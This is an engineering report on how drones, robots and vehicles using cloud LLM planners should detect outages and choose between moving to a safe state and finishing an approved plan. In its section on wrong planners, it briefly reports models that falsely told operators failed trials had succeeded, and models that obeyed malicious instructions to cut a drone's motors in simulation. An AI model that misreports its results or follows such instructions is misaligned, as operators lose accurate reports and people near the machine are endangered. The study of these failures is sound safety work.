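# When an LLM planner goes offline: moving to a safe state or finishing the approved plan

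## The choice when a language-model planner stops answering

Some robots, drones, vehicles and industrial control systems use a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots, to work out what to do next. A model in this role, called an *LLM planner*, takes in an instruction and a description of the surroundings and produces a goal, a route or a sequence of actions. Simpler and much faster software controls the motors and other actuators. The planner often runs in a distant data centre, and sometimes it stops answering while the machine is moving. The machine can then move to a state in which it can wait safely, or carry on with the last plan it received.

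Engineers of spacecraft, drones and driverless cars faced this choice long before language models. An LLM planner makes it more pressing because its answers take seconds, the delay varies, and they may have to travel over a radio link. The planner is *offline* when it gives no usable answer before the *planner deadline*, the latest moment at which the machine can receive a new plan and still use it safely. A crash, a lost link, an overloaded server or the withdrawal of the model can take it offline.

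A correct command can arrive too late to be used. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, let language models command real quadcopters inside netted cages. On one attempt, the aircraft sank because of a heat problem and landed by itself. A slow reasoning model issued the correct command to move 0.67 seconds later, and the server between the model and the aircraft rejected it.

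### The layers, and what survives without the planner

Drone researchers increasingly separate slow reasoning from fast control, according to the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), which compares the two to the cerebrum and the cerebellum. In Ramos Silva and Burke's main simulated trials, the models took a median of 0.65 to 3.05 seconds per turn, depending on the model, while the loops that keep the aircraft level ran on board at hundreds of cycles per second. *Intelligent Multi-UAV Navigation in ITNTNs* (2026) puts a large model on a high-altitude platform, where it issues directives every 5 seconds, with a tactical layer and a fast flight layer beneath it.

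A checker sits between the planner and the controller. In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), an LLM writes a complete drone mission in one call, and a separate program tests each motion command against an altitude band and a geofence, a virtual boundary around the take-off point. The program trims altitudes outside the band and aborts actions that would cross the boundary. Checks of this kind take almost no time compared with planning. The safety checks on Ramos Silva and Burke's server added a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call.

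An *approved plan* is one that a person or a checking program accepted before execution, under stated assumptions. For a drone, the assumptions might be that the corridor is clear, the wind is below a limit and the battery will last. The *approved trajectory* is the part of the plan that fixes the path and its timing.

Assumptions can fail after a plan is approved, so the last layer is an *execution monitor*, software that checks independently of the planner whether they still hold. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes one for ground robots. Before each action, the software tests whether the action's preconditions are true, computes a route, and scores the waypoints against formal rules for movement. If the score is negative, it blocks the action, records a fact such as "route blocked", and sends that fact to the planner, which can then choose another action. With the planner offline, software like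 this could still detect the blocked route, but it would have no way to get an alternative.

If the machine loses only its planner, it keeps its stability, checks, monitor and whatever part of the plan it already holds. Ramos Silva and Burke tested in simulation whether an aircraft could continue a plan it already held. They uploaded a survey route to the autopilot and killed the program that had started it. For about four minutes nothing was attached to the command server, but the aircraft flew on, reaching four more mission items in that time and 27 of 28 overall. The 28th, the return home, ended in a normal landing. In an earlier run of 37.8 minutes, the aircraft completed all 19 items despite a similar gap. These runs are evidence that an aircraft can continue an uploaded plan after the program that started it stops. They are weaker evidence about LLM outages, because a script flew the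 longer mission and, in the server's managed-mission mode, a model can only monitor the flight.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) also separates safety from task completion, in a proof. Its safety guarantee holds whatever the foundation model does, but completing the task requires a planner that finds a valid plan whenever one exists. Nobody can assume a foundation model will do that, so the implementation limits the number of planner calls, which doesn't affect the safety guarantee. If such a robot loses its planner, it can't complete its task, but it remains safe. This result is more reassuring for a machine that can stand still than for an aircraft, which uses up its battery while it waits.

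If the checker runs on the same remote server as the planner, one outage removes both and leaves the machine with only what is on board. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, therefore says that balance, load support, braking and the move to a low-risk condition should work locally during a network failure. It also says that losing the connection should revoke any capability whose assumptions no longer hold.

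How much work the machine has left when the planner stops depends on what the planner normally sends. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), another survey, treats the planner's output interface as the core design choice in layered drone systems. In the systems it lists, the planner may send a region of the camera image to fly towards, a task specification, or a set of points on a map. After an outage, a machine with one target has seconds of work left, while one with a full route may have many minutes.

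### Two policies and two compromises

A *safe state* is a condition the system can hold without the planner, at acceptable risk, for a stated time. The time limit is needed because a drone, for example, can hover safely only while its battery lasts. Road-vehicle engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable, stopped state an automated vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip, though a stopped robotaxi can still block a road. A *backup manoeuvre* is a prepared motion that takes the system from its present course into a safe state.

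Under safe-state fallback, the machine starts its backup manoeuvre as soon as it finds the planner offline. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a similar method for when the software finds no acceptable action. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers verified in advance for every state in its operating range. If that fails, it backs up to the last state in which it had an acceptable action, then searches again for a plan, and finally asks a human to take over. Stopping first is appealing because it requires no new planning. However, the same paper warns that a system which is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful. Some machines also cannot stop safely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, supporting a person, or holding something hot or fragile.

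The opposite policy is to continue the approved plan, either to its end or to its *plan expiry*, the time or event after which the machine may no longer follow the plan without fresh approval. Uysal and colleagues call their fixed plans brittle when the scene changes, because their system deals with a new obstacle only once an action fails. Continuing the plan therefore requires a working execution monitor. The designer must also prepare a safe state for the machine to enter if the monitor detects partway through that one of the plan's assumptions is false.

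One compromise is to continue only to the next safe stopping point. This keeps the machine from halting somewhere unsafe and limits how long it follows an ageing plan. Some systems do this with a *committed trajectory*, an approved trajectory that ends with a checked backup manoeuvre.

The other compromise is to hand over to a simpler onboard planner that handles fewer situations. Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated drone in *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*. The drone used a state machine, a fixed set of rules running 30 to 50 times a second, to follow painted lines and read QR codes at intersections. A vision-language model, an LLM that also takes in images, advised it. In the normal scene, the state machine completed every mission without the model. When the researchers corrupted half of the QR codes, it completed none, while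 the drone with the largest model succeeded in 78.6% of trials. The samples were small, with as few as five trials per configuration, but the state machine could clearly replace the model only when its rules covered the scene.

### An inspection drone in two settings

We can compare the four responses using the example of an inspection drone that is flying at 8 m/s when its cloud-based LLM planner goes offline. All figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular aircraft.

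In the short-leg setting, the planner sends one short stretch of path at a time, and the drone has 60 m of checked path left, or 7.5 seconds of flight at 8 m/s. In the whole-route setting, a checker approved the entire route before take-off. The drone is 60 seconds (480 m) from its home pad, and a prepared landing pad lies 20 seconds (160 m) ahead.

| Response | Short-leg setting | Whole-route setting |
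|---|---|---|
| Move to a safe state now | Brake to a hover at once | Brake to a hover at once, or land below |
| Continue the approved plan | Fly on, then stop within the 60 m | Fly 60 seconds and land at the home pad |
| Continue to the next safe stopping point | Fly on only to a better place to hover, if the 60 m contain one | Fly 20 seconds and land at the prepared pad |
| Hand over to a simpler planner | Let an onboard route finder choose the next leg | Let an onboard route finder choose between the pads |

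The planner deadline in the short-leg setting is shorter than 7.5 seconds, because the drone needs part of the 60 m to stop and the checker needs time to examine a new leg. At the response speeds in Ramos Silva and Burke's main trials, most answers would arrive in time. When they ran small models on a laptop, the median turn took between 14.5 and 35.3 seconds. A planner that slow would count as offline on nearly every short leg, even when working normally. On the whole route, the same delay might not matter.

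Liu, Ohsita and colleagues simulated a ground robot in the position of the short-leg drone (*Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, 2026). A stand-in for the cloud model took about 6 seconds to supply each waypoint, and the waypoints were 5 to 6 m apart. At its top speed of 0.22 m/s, the robot took about 23 seconds to cover 5 m, a distance the drone covers in well under a second. Requests timed out after 15 seconds, so one failed request and one successful retry used up nearly all of the 23 seconds, even if the robot sent the first request as it set off. If the robot reached its waypoint before receiving the next one, it stopped there and waited, which does a wheeled robot in a corridor very little harm.

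### An absent planner and a wrong one

A planner can fail by giving no usable answer, or by answering, perhaps promptly, with a plan that is dangerous or fails the task. A timer detects only silence, so it misses the second kind of failure. Of the 123 failed trials that Ramos Silva and Burke classified, the model reported 62 to the operator as successes, and in 30 of those it was repeating a false status message from the researchers' own server.

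The checker has to guard against a wrong planner, but it can enforce only the rules it contains. In the same simulations, models given malicious instructions completed the server's confirmation procedure and cut the motors, although the limits on altitude, speed and position held throughout.

Even when a planner is still running, the drone can be left without a plan if a checker rejects the planner's answers. Sodre and colleagues' software discarded every answer that broke the required format. Their smallest model was also the fastest, at 0.7 seconds, but only 14.5% of its answers in the normal scene had a valid format. With that model attached, the drone completed no missions in that scene, although the state machine alone completed them all. In Uysal and colleagues' system, an invalid plan either ends the mission or triggers a limited number of new attempts. If those run out in mid-air,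 the drone has no valid new plan, just as if the model had crashed.

A planner can also go offline because people have withdrawn it for giving bad plans. The plan still in the drone's memory came from the same model, so the outage is evidence against that plan, and a drone that continues is relying on the checker to have caught any errors in it. A dropped radio link is not evidence against the plan, so the two outages can call for different responses even if they look identical from the drone.

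Is it safer to move to a safe state or to finish the approved plan, and under what conditions? A comparison has to count harm on the way to the safe state and while waiting in it, as well as harm from following a plan that no longer fits the situation. It also has to separate safety from success, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* does in its scoring. A drone that lands early with its inspection unfinished is a safe failure, while one that reaches the home pad after passing too close to a worker is an unsafe success. In the short-leg setting, the two policies differ for at most 7.5 seconds before both end in a hover. In the whole-route setting, they differ for up to a minute, and the planner is no longer monitoring the ground covered in that time.

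## Detecting that the planner has failed

Until a machine detects an outage, it keeps following its old plan by default. If detection is slow, even a machine designed to stop at once will spend some time following a plan that the planner is no longer updating. Designers first need to work out how long the machine can safely do this.

### The time budget

Detection time, decision time and manoeuvre time must add up to less than the time to the hazard. For the inspection drone in the short-leg setting, the hazard is the end of its 60 m of checked path, because the space beyond that point has not been checked for obstacles.

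A drone braking from speed v at a steady deceleration a travels v²/2a metres before it stops. At 8 m/s and 4 m/s², that is 8 m. If the drone has 60 m in which to stop, it can fly the first 52 m at 8 m/s, which gives it 6.5 seconds to detect the outage and decide what to do before it must brake.

It is easier to do this sum in metres than in seconds. Braking takes 2 seconds, so the drone comes to rest 8.5 seconds after the outage, which looks too late when the checked path lasts only 7.5 seconds. But the 7.5 seconds assume full speed throughout, and a braking drone takes longer to reach the end. The condition in metres avoids the confusion, with d as the length of checked path:

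v × (detection time + decision time) + v²/2a ≤ d

If the drone starts braking after 6.5 seconds, it stops exactly at the end of the path. Reserving 10 m for wind and position error reduces that time to 5.25 seconds. Without the reserve, the drone has 3.5 seconds before it must brake at 12 m/s and 14.5 seconds at 4 m/s. In the whole-route setting, it has 19 seconds before it must brake to stop over the prepared pad 160 m ahead.

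### What each failure looks like from the machine

| Failure | What the machine receives | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused connection | An error, usually at once | The first failed call |
| Timeout | Nothing | A timer |
| Rate limit | A "too many requests" error | The error code |
| Slow answers | A valid plan, too late to use | A timer set to the planner deadline |
| Malformed plan | Text that the software can't read as a plan | A format check |
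| Refusal | An explanation instead of a plan, or an answer from a substitute model | A format check, and a check of which model answered |
| Well-formed but worse plan | A plan in the right format, at the normal speed | The checker and execution monitor, in part |

Most severe incidents at model providers produce an explicit error. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 74% produced code 500, the general code for a server fault, 10% a timeout code, 9% "service unavailable" and 3% "too many requests". Customers probably hit rate limits more often than the 3% suggests, because exceeding a quota returns the same code without any incident at the provider.

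A success code doesn't prove that a plan has arrived. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of companies that host open-weight models, found success codes attached to error messages, and failures that returned an empty body. Software between the model and the machine can also hide the problem. Conductor, a program that runs multi-step AI tasks, counts a malformed answer as a completed model call, according to its documentation, *Failure semantics for AI agents*. The next step then fails and retries, but Conductor doesn't call the model again. The documentation recommends adding a separate validation step, which on a drone should run on board.

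Refusals can come from a filter in front of the model. When Anthropic brought back its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026, it added a filter against misuse in cyberattacks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A planner that writes its missions as code could plausibly trigger such a filter, and the machine would then receive a plan from a model its designers may never have tested.

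A planner failure is hardest to detect when the plans get worse but stay in the right format. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's account, which an engineer's essay, *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (tianpan.co), summarises. The service kept returning success codes, and customers' health checks passed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 14.5% of the severe incidents it analysed at Microsoft, from 2020 to early 2024, the service returned invalid output without an error. People rather than monitors found 38.3% of all the generative-AI incidents in the study's data, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services.

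### Timeouts, heartbeats and failure counts

A *timeout* is the longest the machine will wait for an answer. It is hard to set for a language model because normal delays vary so much. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) measured calls to commercial models with the question and answer length held fixed, and the slowest took up to 69 times as long as the fastest. Delays also depend on the provider. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, some providers were slow on fewer than 0.3% of calls and others on nearly 5%.

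A short timeout detects an outage early but also counts some slow answers as failures. Suppose that 5% of a healthy planner's answers miss the timeout. A drone that makes 100 calls per flight and stops after a single miss would stop about five times per flight even though the planner was working. If it stops only after three misses in a row, the chance that any given three consecutive calls cause a false stop is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. This assumes that the delays are independent, but a busy server tends to delay many calls together, so the true chance is higher. Waiting for three misses also makes detection take three times as long.

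Providers face the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft monitor that raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed over 60 minutes, and note that a lower threshold or a shorter window would cause more false alarms. Even so, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported for generative-AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. A 60-minute window is too long for a drone in flight, which must detect a failure itself from a handful of calls.

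*Retries* recover from brief faults, but they use up the budget. Conductor's documentation gives an example configuration with a 60-second timeout and three retries, which follow pauses of 5, 10 and 20 seconds. If every call times out, the software stops retrying after 275 seconds, by which time the drone would have flown 2.2 km. Settings like these suit office software, but a developer who copies them into a robot may not notice the problem until the first outage. Retries from many machines can also prolong an overload.

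A *heartbeat* is a small message sent at regular intervals to show that a component is still running. If the server sends one every half second and the drone reacts after three missed beats, it detects a lost link in about 1.5 to 2 seconds, or 12 to 16 m of flight. However, the server can keep sending heartbeats while the model behind it is stuck, so the drone also needs a timer on the plans.

The most dependable timer starts the braking manoeuvre, whatever the cause of the failure, when no approved new leg has arrived and only the braking distance and the reserve remain. It catches every failure in the table except a well-formed bad plan, and it never stops the drone earlier than necessary. Heartbeats and error codes are still useful because an earlier warning gives the drone time to pick a better place to stop, and knowing the type of failure helps determine how far it should rely on the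 plan it has.

### A solar telescope with four levels of fallback

A solar telescope in China has a complete detection and fallback scheme for an LLM planner. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a system that has run at the Ganyu station since April 2026. A cloud-based language model chooses what to observe, using reports from three software agents that watch the clouds, the quality of the data and active regions on the Sun. Because remote stations have unreliable connections, the system can drop through four levels:

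- **Level 0:** the cloud model makes the decisions.
- **Level 1:** the three agents stop using a language model and produce plain data summaries in under 100 milliseconds, while a smaller language model at the station takes over the decisions.
- **Level 2:** if the local model fails too, the telescope's older rule-based scheduler takes over.
- **Level 3:** people operate the telescope by hand.

A health monitor repeatedly checks whether the cloud model responds. After three consecutive failures, each with a 5-second timeout, the system drops to Level 1. One successful call returns it to Level 0. The system switches levels without restarting and logs every change with a timestamp.

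Level 1 is the least proven part. Tong and colleagues hadn't yet compared the local model with the cloud model, because the station lacked the hardware to run the local one. Level 2 has a much longer record, since the rule-based scheduler had already run the telescope for two and a half years. Most of the published validation used replays of archived observations, so it tested the quality of the decisions more than the response to live outages.

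Three timeouts of 5 seconds take at least 15 seconds. At 8 m/s, the inspection drone would fly 120 m in that time, twice the length of its checked path, and would pass the end of the path during the second call. At half that speed, it would still use up all 60 m before it began to brake. The delay could also be longer than 15 seconds. Tong and colleagues report only that a mode switch takes under 60 seconds, and in 60 seconds at 8 m/s the drone could fly 480 m, the whole distance to its home pad in the whole-route setting.

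The telescope can tolerate the delay. Its earlier control system took a magnetic-field measurement every 15 minutes and an image of the Sun's upper layers every 3 minutes, so a one-minute gap would lose at most a little data. Separate software checks, electronic checks and mechanical stops also protect the hardware from bad commands. With 2-second timeouts, the same rule would be just fast enough for the drone, leaving half a second for the decision. But the slowest models in Ramos Silva and Burke's main trials took a median of about 3 seconds per turn, so with those models the drone would often classify a working planner as failed.

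Counting consecutive failures also handles intermittent faults badly. A planner that fails on every second call never fails three times in a row, so the monitor would leave it in charge indefinitely. A planner that fails three times, answers once and fails again would send the system back and forth between levels. That is tolerable for a telescope, but a moving machine needs a stricter rule for resuming. Counting failures over a window, such as three of the last five calls, would catch both patterns, but a chance run of slow answers would also trigger it more often.

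### How often commercial models fail, and for how long

No public record covers outages of LLM planners on robots, so the best evidence comes from the commercial services that many of them call. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the incident reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. These figures are for the interfaces (APIs) through which other software calls the models:

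| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resolve an incident | 1.23 hours | 0.77 hours |
| Mean time to resolve | 2.56 hours | 2.81 hours |
| Median time between incidents | 1.99 days | 2.09 days |
| Mean time between incidents | 5.64 days | 5.22 days |

The means are well above the medians because a few incidents last a very long time. For each provider, more than 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours, but 6 to 8% lasted over a day. Only 8.55% of Anthropic's incidents ended within 10 minutes, so it isn't safe to assume that the planner will come back before a hovering drone's battery runs down.

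With a mean of 5.64 days between incidents, one would begin during roughly 1 in 800 ten-minute flights. A fleet making 100 such flights a day would have an affected flight about every eight days. The real rate could be lower, since many incidents affect only some customers, or higher, since the estimate leaves out lost radio links. Incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, when an American inspection fleet is likely to be flying.

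In more recent records, interruptions still appear to be common. On its public status page, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% uptime for the Claude API over the 90 days to 10 June 2026. The figure for the 90 days to 26 August was 99.46%, which is still nearly 12 hours of downtime. Uptime figures can understate disruption. Chu and colleagues note that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. The incidents Anthropic logged for its models and API in November 2026 lasted from four minutes to about two and a half hours.

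OpenAI's recent incidents vary as much in length. OpenAI's *Elevated error rate for Responses API* (2026) shows 73 minutes between the first notice and the final all-clear on 1 May. In April, the API intermittently rejected valid credentials for 36 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated 401 errors for API endpoints* (2026). Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) lists between 3 and 15 API incidents in each month from April to October. In June, at least one incident was open 54% of the time, compared with 1% in August. An open incident isn't the same as downtime, and the June figure mainly shows how long partial faults can last.

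A machine can't use a status page to detect that its planner has failed. On 14 August, one fault began to affect Claude services at 20:00 UTC, and Anthropic posted its first notice of it at 23:57. On 24 August the notice came faster, but still 16 minutes after the errors began.

A second provider helps if it fails at different times from the first. Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers, but when one Anthropic service had an outage, its other services usually had one the same day. Different providers can still share a weak point. In November 2025, a fault at the network company Cloudflare took down ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity together for about three hours, according to tianpan.co.

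### Withdrawals that last for weeks

A model can also go offline because someone orders its removal. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available.

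Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore cloud access as quickly as possible. Bove (2026) also reported the 1 July return in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

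No retry policy helps with a withdrawal of this kind, but switching to another model from the same company would have worked. The designer has to test that switch in advance. According to tianpan.co, a prompt that gets clean structured data from one model may get the same data wrapped in extra formatting from another, and a drone's format check could reject every such answer. A backup model that hasn't been tested with that check might turn a partial outage into a complete one.

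### Doubt about the last approved plans

The fault that eventually takes a planner offline may corrupt its answers first. Chen and colleagues describe faulty processors that returned gibberish before anyone fixed them. If the checker rejects several plans shortly before the planner goes offline, a plan it accepted between those rejections deserves less trust than usual.

A checker's approval is weaker evidence that a plan is safe when the planner has failed. Suppose that 1% of a healthy planner's plans are dangerous, and that the checker rejects 90% of the dangerous plans and accepts all the good ones. About 0.1% of approved plans are then dangerous. If a fault raises the share of dangerous plans to 20%, about 2.4% of approved plans are dangerous. An approved plan is now about 24 times as likely to be dangerous, even though the checker works as well as before.

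Malformed or contradictory plans are stronger evidence of planner failure than slow answers are. They point to a fault in the model or its hardware. Slow answers may only mean that the service is busy, and a late plan can still be a good one. It isn't clear how often bad output precedes an outage, because Chen and colleagues classified each incident only by its main symptom.

The machine can act on these signs if it stores the time of each approval and a record of rejections, delays and format errors. If the planner goes offline after a run of bad answers, the machine can treat the plans approved since the first sign as suspect and make them expire sooner. In the short-leg setting, this is a reason to brake at once instead of using the rest of the 60 m. In the whole-route setting, the checker approved the plan before take-off, perhaps long before the trouble began, so the plan may still be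 sound.

However, the first visible sign may come well after the fault. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft standard for reporting faults that produce no error, has a term for the interval before the first monitoring signal. Any plan from that interval could be bad without anything in the machine's log to mark it, so the designer should set the cut-off some way before the first sign.

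## Choosing a safe state that can be reached and held

Once a machine has detected that its planner is offline, it needs a safe state it can move to without the planner's help. The designer therefore has to prepare safe states in advance and give the onboard software a simple way to choose between them. Stopping is often the right choice, but a machine that stops can fall over, drop what it is carrying, drain its battery or block an ambulance.

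### Four tests for a safe state

A designer can put each candidate state through four tests, and the onboard software can repeat them while the machine is working:

1. Can the machine reach the state from where it is now, at its present speed and with the energy, brakes and sensors it has left?
2. Is the way there safe, both for the machine and for people nearby?
3. Can the machine hold the state without the planner, and without anything else that the same outage may have removed?
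4. How long can it hold the state, and what will it do when that time runs out?

In the short-leg setting, the inspection drone would normally hover. It needs 8 m to brake from 8 m/s, so it can reach a hover as long as more than 8 m of checked path remains. Braking along that path is safe because a checker has already examined it. To hold the hover, the drone needs its flight controller and a position fix, and it has both on board. The battery limits how long it can hover. If the drone has ten minutes of charge, needs one minute to descend and keeps two in reserve, it can hover for seven minutes.

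Most of the incidents that Chu and colleagues recorded at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted much longer than seven minutes. The drone therefore needs another safe state after the hover, such as sitting on the ground below, and the designer has to test that state too. If the ground below is a river or a busy road, the drone must leave for a landing pad while it still has enough charge to reach one. A sequence of safe states should end in one that the machine can hold with its power off.

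The same tests give different answers for other machines:

| Machine and candidate state | Can it get there? | Is the way safe? | Can it hold without the planner? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot: brake and stand still | Almost always | Yes, unless someone is close behind | Yes, if the brakes lock on a slope | Hours, unless it blocks a door |
| Balancing humanoid: kneel or sit | Only from some postures | Needs a clear patch of floor | Yes, once it is down | Indefinitely, with the motors off |
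| Drone: hover, then land | While it has room to brake | Needs clear ground below | Yes, with an onboard position fix | Minutes in the air, indefinitely on the ground |
| Car in a motorway lane: stop on the hard shoulder | Only where there is a shoulder | May need to cross other lanes | Yes | Until a recovery crew arrives |
| Robot holding a hazardous load: set it down | Only if a suitable surface is in reach | The load must not pass over people | Yes, if the load is stable | Depends on the load |
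| Half-finished network or database change: undo it | Only if every step can be reversed | Steps may need undoing in a set order | Yes | Indefinitely |

On a motorway, a stop in lane is the easiest state for a car to reach but one of the worst to hold. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at a gentle 3 m/s² needs 150 m and 10 seconds to stop. It can do this almost anywhere, but it then depends on every driver behind to notice it. To reach the hard shoulder, the car must find a gap and change lanes, so it needs onboard software that can do both without the planner. Where there is no shoulder, driving on slowly to the next exit may be the only option that passes all four tests.

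The software example has no moving parts, but stopping can still do damage. Suppose an LLM planner is changing the addresses of ten network switches and goes offline after the sixth. If the system freezes, six switches may be unable to communicate with the other four. Databases avoid this problem with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. An open transaction can lock the records it has touched, so the system can't leave it open for long. Some routers offer similar protection, restoring their old settings unless an operator confirms the new ones within a set time. This works even when the change has cut the router's own connection. But some steps can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting the only backup. After such a step, finishing the approved plan may be safer than stopping halfway.

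### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0:** the machine cuts the power to its actuators at once, and friction, mechanical brakes or gravity bring it to rest.
- **Category 1:** the machine uses power to make a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2:** the machine makes a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

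A wheeled robot on a level floor can usually tolerate any of the three stop categories. A standing humanoid falls over if it loses power, but it can stand still under category 2 for as long as its battery lasts, or kneel and then switch off under category 1. A robot arm holding a hot pan is safe under category 0 only if its joints lock and its gripper stays closed without power. The standard doesn't cover drones in flight, but cutting the motors in the air would be a category 0 stop, hovering resembles category 2, and landing before switching off resembles category 1.

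Category 0 suits faults in which the controller can't be trusted to manage the stop. A planner outage leaves the controller working, so there is seldom a reason to cut the power at once. Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. Connecting the outage detector to the existing emergency stop circuit is therefore suitable only for a machine that can rest safely without power, or that can first move into a position where it can.

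The stop categories also don't specify where the machine comes to rest, so a car can stop in the middle lane of a motorway and still meet the definition of a category 1 stop.

### Stopping first, and when it fails

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a fallback ladder in which the robot always tries to brake before it backs up, replans or calls a person. The robot can rely on braking because, while everything is still working, the software confirms before each stretch of motion that the robot could still perform its verified braking manoeuvre at the end of that stretch.

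Checking only the next stretch for collisions would not be enough. A drone flying at 8 m/s toward a wall 9 m away can continue for half a second without hitting anything, but it then has 5 m left and needs 8 m to stop. The stopping check would have blocked that half second of flight.

The tests used simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 trials of each version. With no safety checks, the robot collided in 18% of trials. With the full set of checks and the ladder, it collided in only 4%, but it got stuck in 17%, up from 12%, and had to use the ladder in 11%. When a learned model also ranked the permitted actions, the robot got stuck in 9% of trials and used the ladder in 8%. This is good evidence that the checks and the ladder together prevent collisions. It is weaker evidence for stopping itself, because a stuck robot can't harm anyone in a simulator and the experiment didn't test the ladder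 separately from the checks.

A planner outage also weakens the ladder. In the paper's design, the component that proposes actions runs on the robot, so the robot can search for another plan after losing its link. A robot whose LLM planner runs in the cloud loses that option, so after braking and backing up it can only call a person, and the call may need the link that just failed.

Braking is also only as dependable as the designers' model of the robot. The paper lists hazards outside the guarantee, including an unexpected payload that changes the stopping distance and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. If a heavier camera reduces the inspection drone's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the drone needs 10.7 m to stop instead of 8 m.

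*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no single response is safe for every robot. For robots that can't safely stop immediately, it suggests alternatives such as a controlled retreat, moving to a stable support, continuing with less force, or putting the load down safely. The right choice depends on the robot's body and its task. For example, a robot arm helping someone out of a chair should probably finish lowering or raising them before it stops.

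These two positions are compatible if the first rung of the ladder can be something other than braking. A humanoid's verified manoeuvre could be to kneel, and a loaded arm's could be to put the load down. Verification is difficult because the manoeuvre must work from every state in the robot's operating range, and a humanoid halfway up a staircase may have nowhere to kneel. The designer then has to keep the robot off stairs, find another safe state it can reach from there, or accept that it will sometimes have to finish the climb before it can stop safely.

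### What happened when robotaxis stopped

Robotaxis provide some of the best public evidence about automated vehicles that stop in awkward places. No public evidence shows that an LLM planner's failure caused any of the four cases below, but they are relevant because each vehicle had to reach or hold a stop without a person at the wheel.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 m. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and responded by pulling over. Regulators revoked the company's permit, according to the Cyprus Mail, and Cruise eventually stopped operating.

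In this case, the car caused harm while moving to its safe state. It was already stationary, and the side of the road would normally have been a better place to wait, but the software had not registered that a person was under the car. A backup manoeuvre therefore needs its own check of the surroundings just before the machine starts to move. After a collision, the safer default is to stay still until a person has checked the scene. A planner outage alone doesn't cause this kind of sensing error, although a crash could disable the planner and damage the sensors at the same time.

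On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began to stop on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The next day, police said a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction" in more than 100 cars. They reported no injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and their passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

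The police statement is the only widely reported official finding on the cause, and it is very general. As of late April, Baidu had not commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a more specific explanation. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" response that made the cars stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, but it names no source for any of these claims. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) had suggested a similar explanation in April, with a software fault as another possibility.

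If the cloud explanation is right, the cars behaved as designed, and their designers had chosen a state that the cars could reach but not hold safely. This case and the Cruise case together show that a fixed rule won't work, because pulling over would have helped in Wuhan, while staying put would have helped in San Francisco.

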